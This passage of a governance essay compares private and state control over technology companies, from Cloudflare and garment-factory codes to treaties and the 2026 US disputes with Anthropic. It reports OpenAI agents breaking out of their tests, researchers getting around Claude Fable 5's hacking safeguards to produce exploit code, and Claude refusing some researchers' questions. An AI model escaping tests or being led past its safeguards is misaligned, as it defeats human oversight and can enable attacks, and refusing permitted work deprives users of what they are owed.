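By August 2022, Cloudflare had concluded that it should generally not withdraw security services from a site over what the site published. It said that after it dropped 8chan, authoritarian governments had increasingly asked it to drop human rights organizations, often quoting its own justification. Three days after publishing this policy, it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment campaigns. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, cited an immediate threat to human life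 and said the police were not moving fast enough. He also called the decision dangerous for a company like his to make. Kiwi Farms later returned with help from other providers.

Prince's doubts were probably sincere, but they did not restrain him for long. A policy that its author can set aside after three days gives users little protection, even if he has a good reason each time. He may well have been right about Kiwi Farms, but he had nobody else to ask, such as a judge who could hear an emergency application that night and reconsider the decision the following week.

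AI developers may also face similar requests from authoritarian governments. When a company shows that it can identify and remove people it considers dangerous, governments learn what they can ask for. A developer that refers users to the police in Canada will find it harder to tell a harsher government that it has no way to report them.

### What private rules achieved in factories

The evidence on private rules is better for the clothing industry than for the internet, because researchers have studied thousands of factory inspections. Many brands buy from countries where the state rarely enforces its own labour laws. Since the 1990s, these brands have written codes of conduct for their suppliers and sent auditors to check compliance.

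*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), by the political scientist Richard Locke and two colleagues, examined Nike's audits of more than 800 factories in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. By Nike's own grades, conditions at almost 80 percent of the suppliers stayed the same or got worse, even though the company had put substantial money and staff into the monitoring programme.

Conditions improved more where Nike's staff also helped a factory schedule its work and raise its quality. A factory that plans badly makes its workers stay late to finish orders, and an auditor can record the overtime without fixing its cause. The brands often made the problem worse by changing orders at short notice. In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013), Locke concluded that private codes can help but do not replace government enforcement, and that the two work best together.

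In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building, but their inspections had not dealt properly with whether it would stay standing. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It differed from the usual code in several ways:

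- It was a contract that unions could enforce against the brands through arbitration.
- Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.
- Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their findings.
- Brands had to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from those that refused to make them.

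More than 200 companies joined, and the Accord covered over 1,600 factories with about two million workers. When its first five-year term ended in 2018, it reported that factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards its engineers had originally found, though most factories still had repairs to finish. Unions also used the arbitration clause, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a claim that it had not made its suppliers repair their buildings quickly enough.

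The binding contract may not deserve all the credit for this progress. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which no union signed and which gave workers' representatives much less power. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs by the end of 2018. Each scheme reported its own figure and covered different factories, so the figures do not prove that the Alliance did better. They do suggest that much of the progress came from what the two schemes had in common: proper engineering inspections, money for repairs and buyers who would take their orders elsewhere.

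The contract still mattered because it gave the unions a remedy if the brands lost interest once Rana Plaza was out of the news. A pledge from an AI developer gives outsiders no such remedy. A developer could sign a comparable agreement with its largest customers, promising to report break-ins to victims within three days and accepting arbitration if it didn't. It would be harder to find someone to represent the people at risk, as the unions did for garment workers. Dentists, furniture shops and Australian patients have nothing in common except that an AI system might harm them.

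The Bangladeshi government's own repair programme for the remaining factories lagged far behind both schemes. The government and factory owners still resented foreign inspectors and pressed the Accord to leave. In 2020, a new national body run by brands, unions and factory owners took over the Accord's work in the country. A private scheme that fills in for a weak state is likely to face similar opposition eventually, and the handover will be more orderly if the scheme has trained its successors.

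### What international law asks of states

A treaty binds the states that agree to it. If it requires safer AI, each state has to pass a law or use existing powers to make its companies comply. Chesterman finds this difference between states and companies in the wording of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states commit to bringing their laws on digital technology into line with human rights, but only "call on" technology companies to respect those rights.

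States have a general duty not to let their territory become a source of serious harm to other states. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states. The duty requires reasonable care, so a state is not automatically liable for everything its companies do.

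If Australia invoked this duty over the Medicare breach, it would have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the danger, and that a careful government would have acted. The United States could answer that OpenAI itself had not noticed. There is also a dispute about whether the duty covers computer intrusions at all. The best-known statement of the rules on prevention, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, concerns harm through physical consequences, and an agent that reads files in a statistics portal causes none. Even if Australia won, the United States would owe the remedy, and OpenAI would pay only if American law required it to.

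The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, also works through states. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force. States that join must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights and democracy. They may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or choose other suitable measures, and they need not apply the convention to national security. A state could therefore join and still leave its frontier developers considerable freedom.

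The UN has made the most progress in providing information. According to Chesterman, its new scientific panel on AI first met in July 2026, and the Global Digital Compact also set up policy dialogues among governments. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that on September 21 the panel published its first thematic brief, about the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their tests. The panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. This is useful advice from people who don't work for any developer. But the panel can't order a company to stop a test, and the governments in the dialogues can do so only under their own laws.

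An international body could become more powerful if it controlled access to something developers need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check whether each country regulates its frontier developers properly. Under a separate treaty, countries without the agency's approval could not import the most advanced AI chips. A developer in such a country would soon run short of computing power, so the treaty would affect the company even though only states had signed it.

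The scheme takes advantage of how few companies make these chips. Belfield notes that many steps in their production involve only one to three firms, while at least six manufacturers make each of the controlled nuclear goods. He admits that the scheme would make much less sense if developers found ways to build frontier models with less computing power or to spread training over many small sites. Chip controls also cannot take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and in that time the few states that control the chips would have to agree to share that control.

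Many people doubt that rivals such as the United States and China would let anyone inspect their AI companies, and Amodei has called the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. In response, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, but the two governments allowed these inspections even though they trusted each other very little.

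### Whether power has moved to companies

In a review of Matthijs Maas's book on how to govern AI globally, Chesterman complains that the book's "we" hides the question of who would govern. He thinks the most important change is that power has shifted from public to private hands. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Their chips, data centres and models are concentrated in a small number of countries, so most other governments have little direct influence over them. The UN estimated in 2024 that only seven states had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and that more than a hundred had joined none.

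This describes Australia's position well. Its parliament could question an OpenAI executive in public, but only because the company sent one. The US government is in a very different position, and Chesterman acknowledges that some states can still control markets and chips. The claim that power has moved from states to companies therefore holds for most states, but the one or two governments that host these companies can still overrule them when they choose to. Two disputes between Washington and Anthropic show how.

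### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, the US Department of Defense was using Claude in classified systems. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the events from a later court opinion. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and the company refused. On March 3, he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

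The president also told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company. It found that the first statute did not allow the designation and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

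On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority read as requiring no hostile intent. The department had also skipped a procedure the statute requires before an exclusion, but the court considered the error harmless.

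The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the majority found this fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malice under this statute as well.

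On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

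The department has a serious argument about legitimacy. Voters chose the government, Congress decides what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Dario Amodei to decide which lawful operations are acceptable. Anthropic can reply that it only declined to sell its product for two purposes, as any supplier may, and that it had stated those limits in the contract.

Anthropic's reply is convincing as long as the department can buy a similar model elsewhere. If Anthropic were so far ahead that no other model could replace its own, the same two clauses would amount to a private veto over military policy. A dominant developer therefore has to justify its conditions in a way that an ordinary supplier does not.

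Besides taking its own business elsewhere, the government also stopped military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now be used against domestic ones whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. A developer that forbids dangerous uses of its model now risks losing business from contractors as well as from the government.

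### The letter that switched off Fable 5

In June the government acted because it thought Anthropic had restricted a model too little, after penalizing the company in March for restricting its model too much. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9 with safeguards against hacking. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of them, which let the model identify certain software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

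The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously share without one. Anthropic itself switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, but it had no other reliable way to obey the order.

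Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If this is right, taking Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people left attackers about as capable as before. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government did not publish the evidence others would need to check that judgment.

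The order did produce a result. During the eighteen days, Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department on a new classifier that recognizes the reported technique and passes such requests to an older model. Anthropic says this blocks more than 99 percent of attempts in tests, according to The Tech Portal. The company also started paying outside researchers to report ways around its safeguards. It might have done both without the order, but probably not in under three weeks.

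In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. He said other departments had not reviewed the letter because letters of this kind do not need such a review (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first. Kessler also mentioned a new executive order under which developers can volunteer their models for government testing up to 30 days before release. He added that companies that did not take part now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal".

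The government did poorly on Bovens's condition of information but better on debate, because a committee of elected politicians could make the responsible official explain himself within weeks. They could also change the law or cut his agency's budget, though they had done neither by the time of the hearing. No outside body has similar power over the employee who decides to ban a user.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policies increasingly reach companies in private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI can infer very little from a letter to Anthropic about what OpenAI itself may release. OpenAI soon received a separate request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported on July 1 in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.
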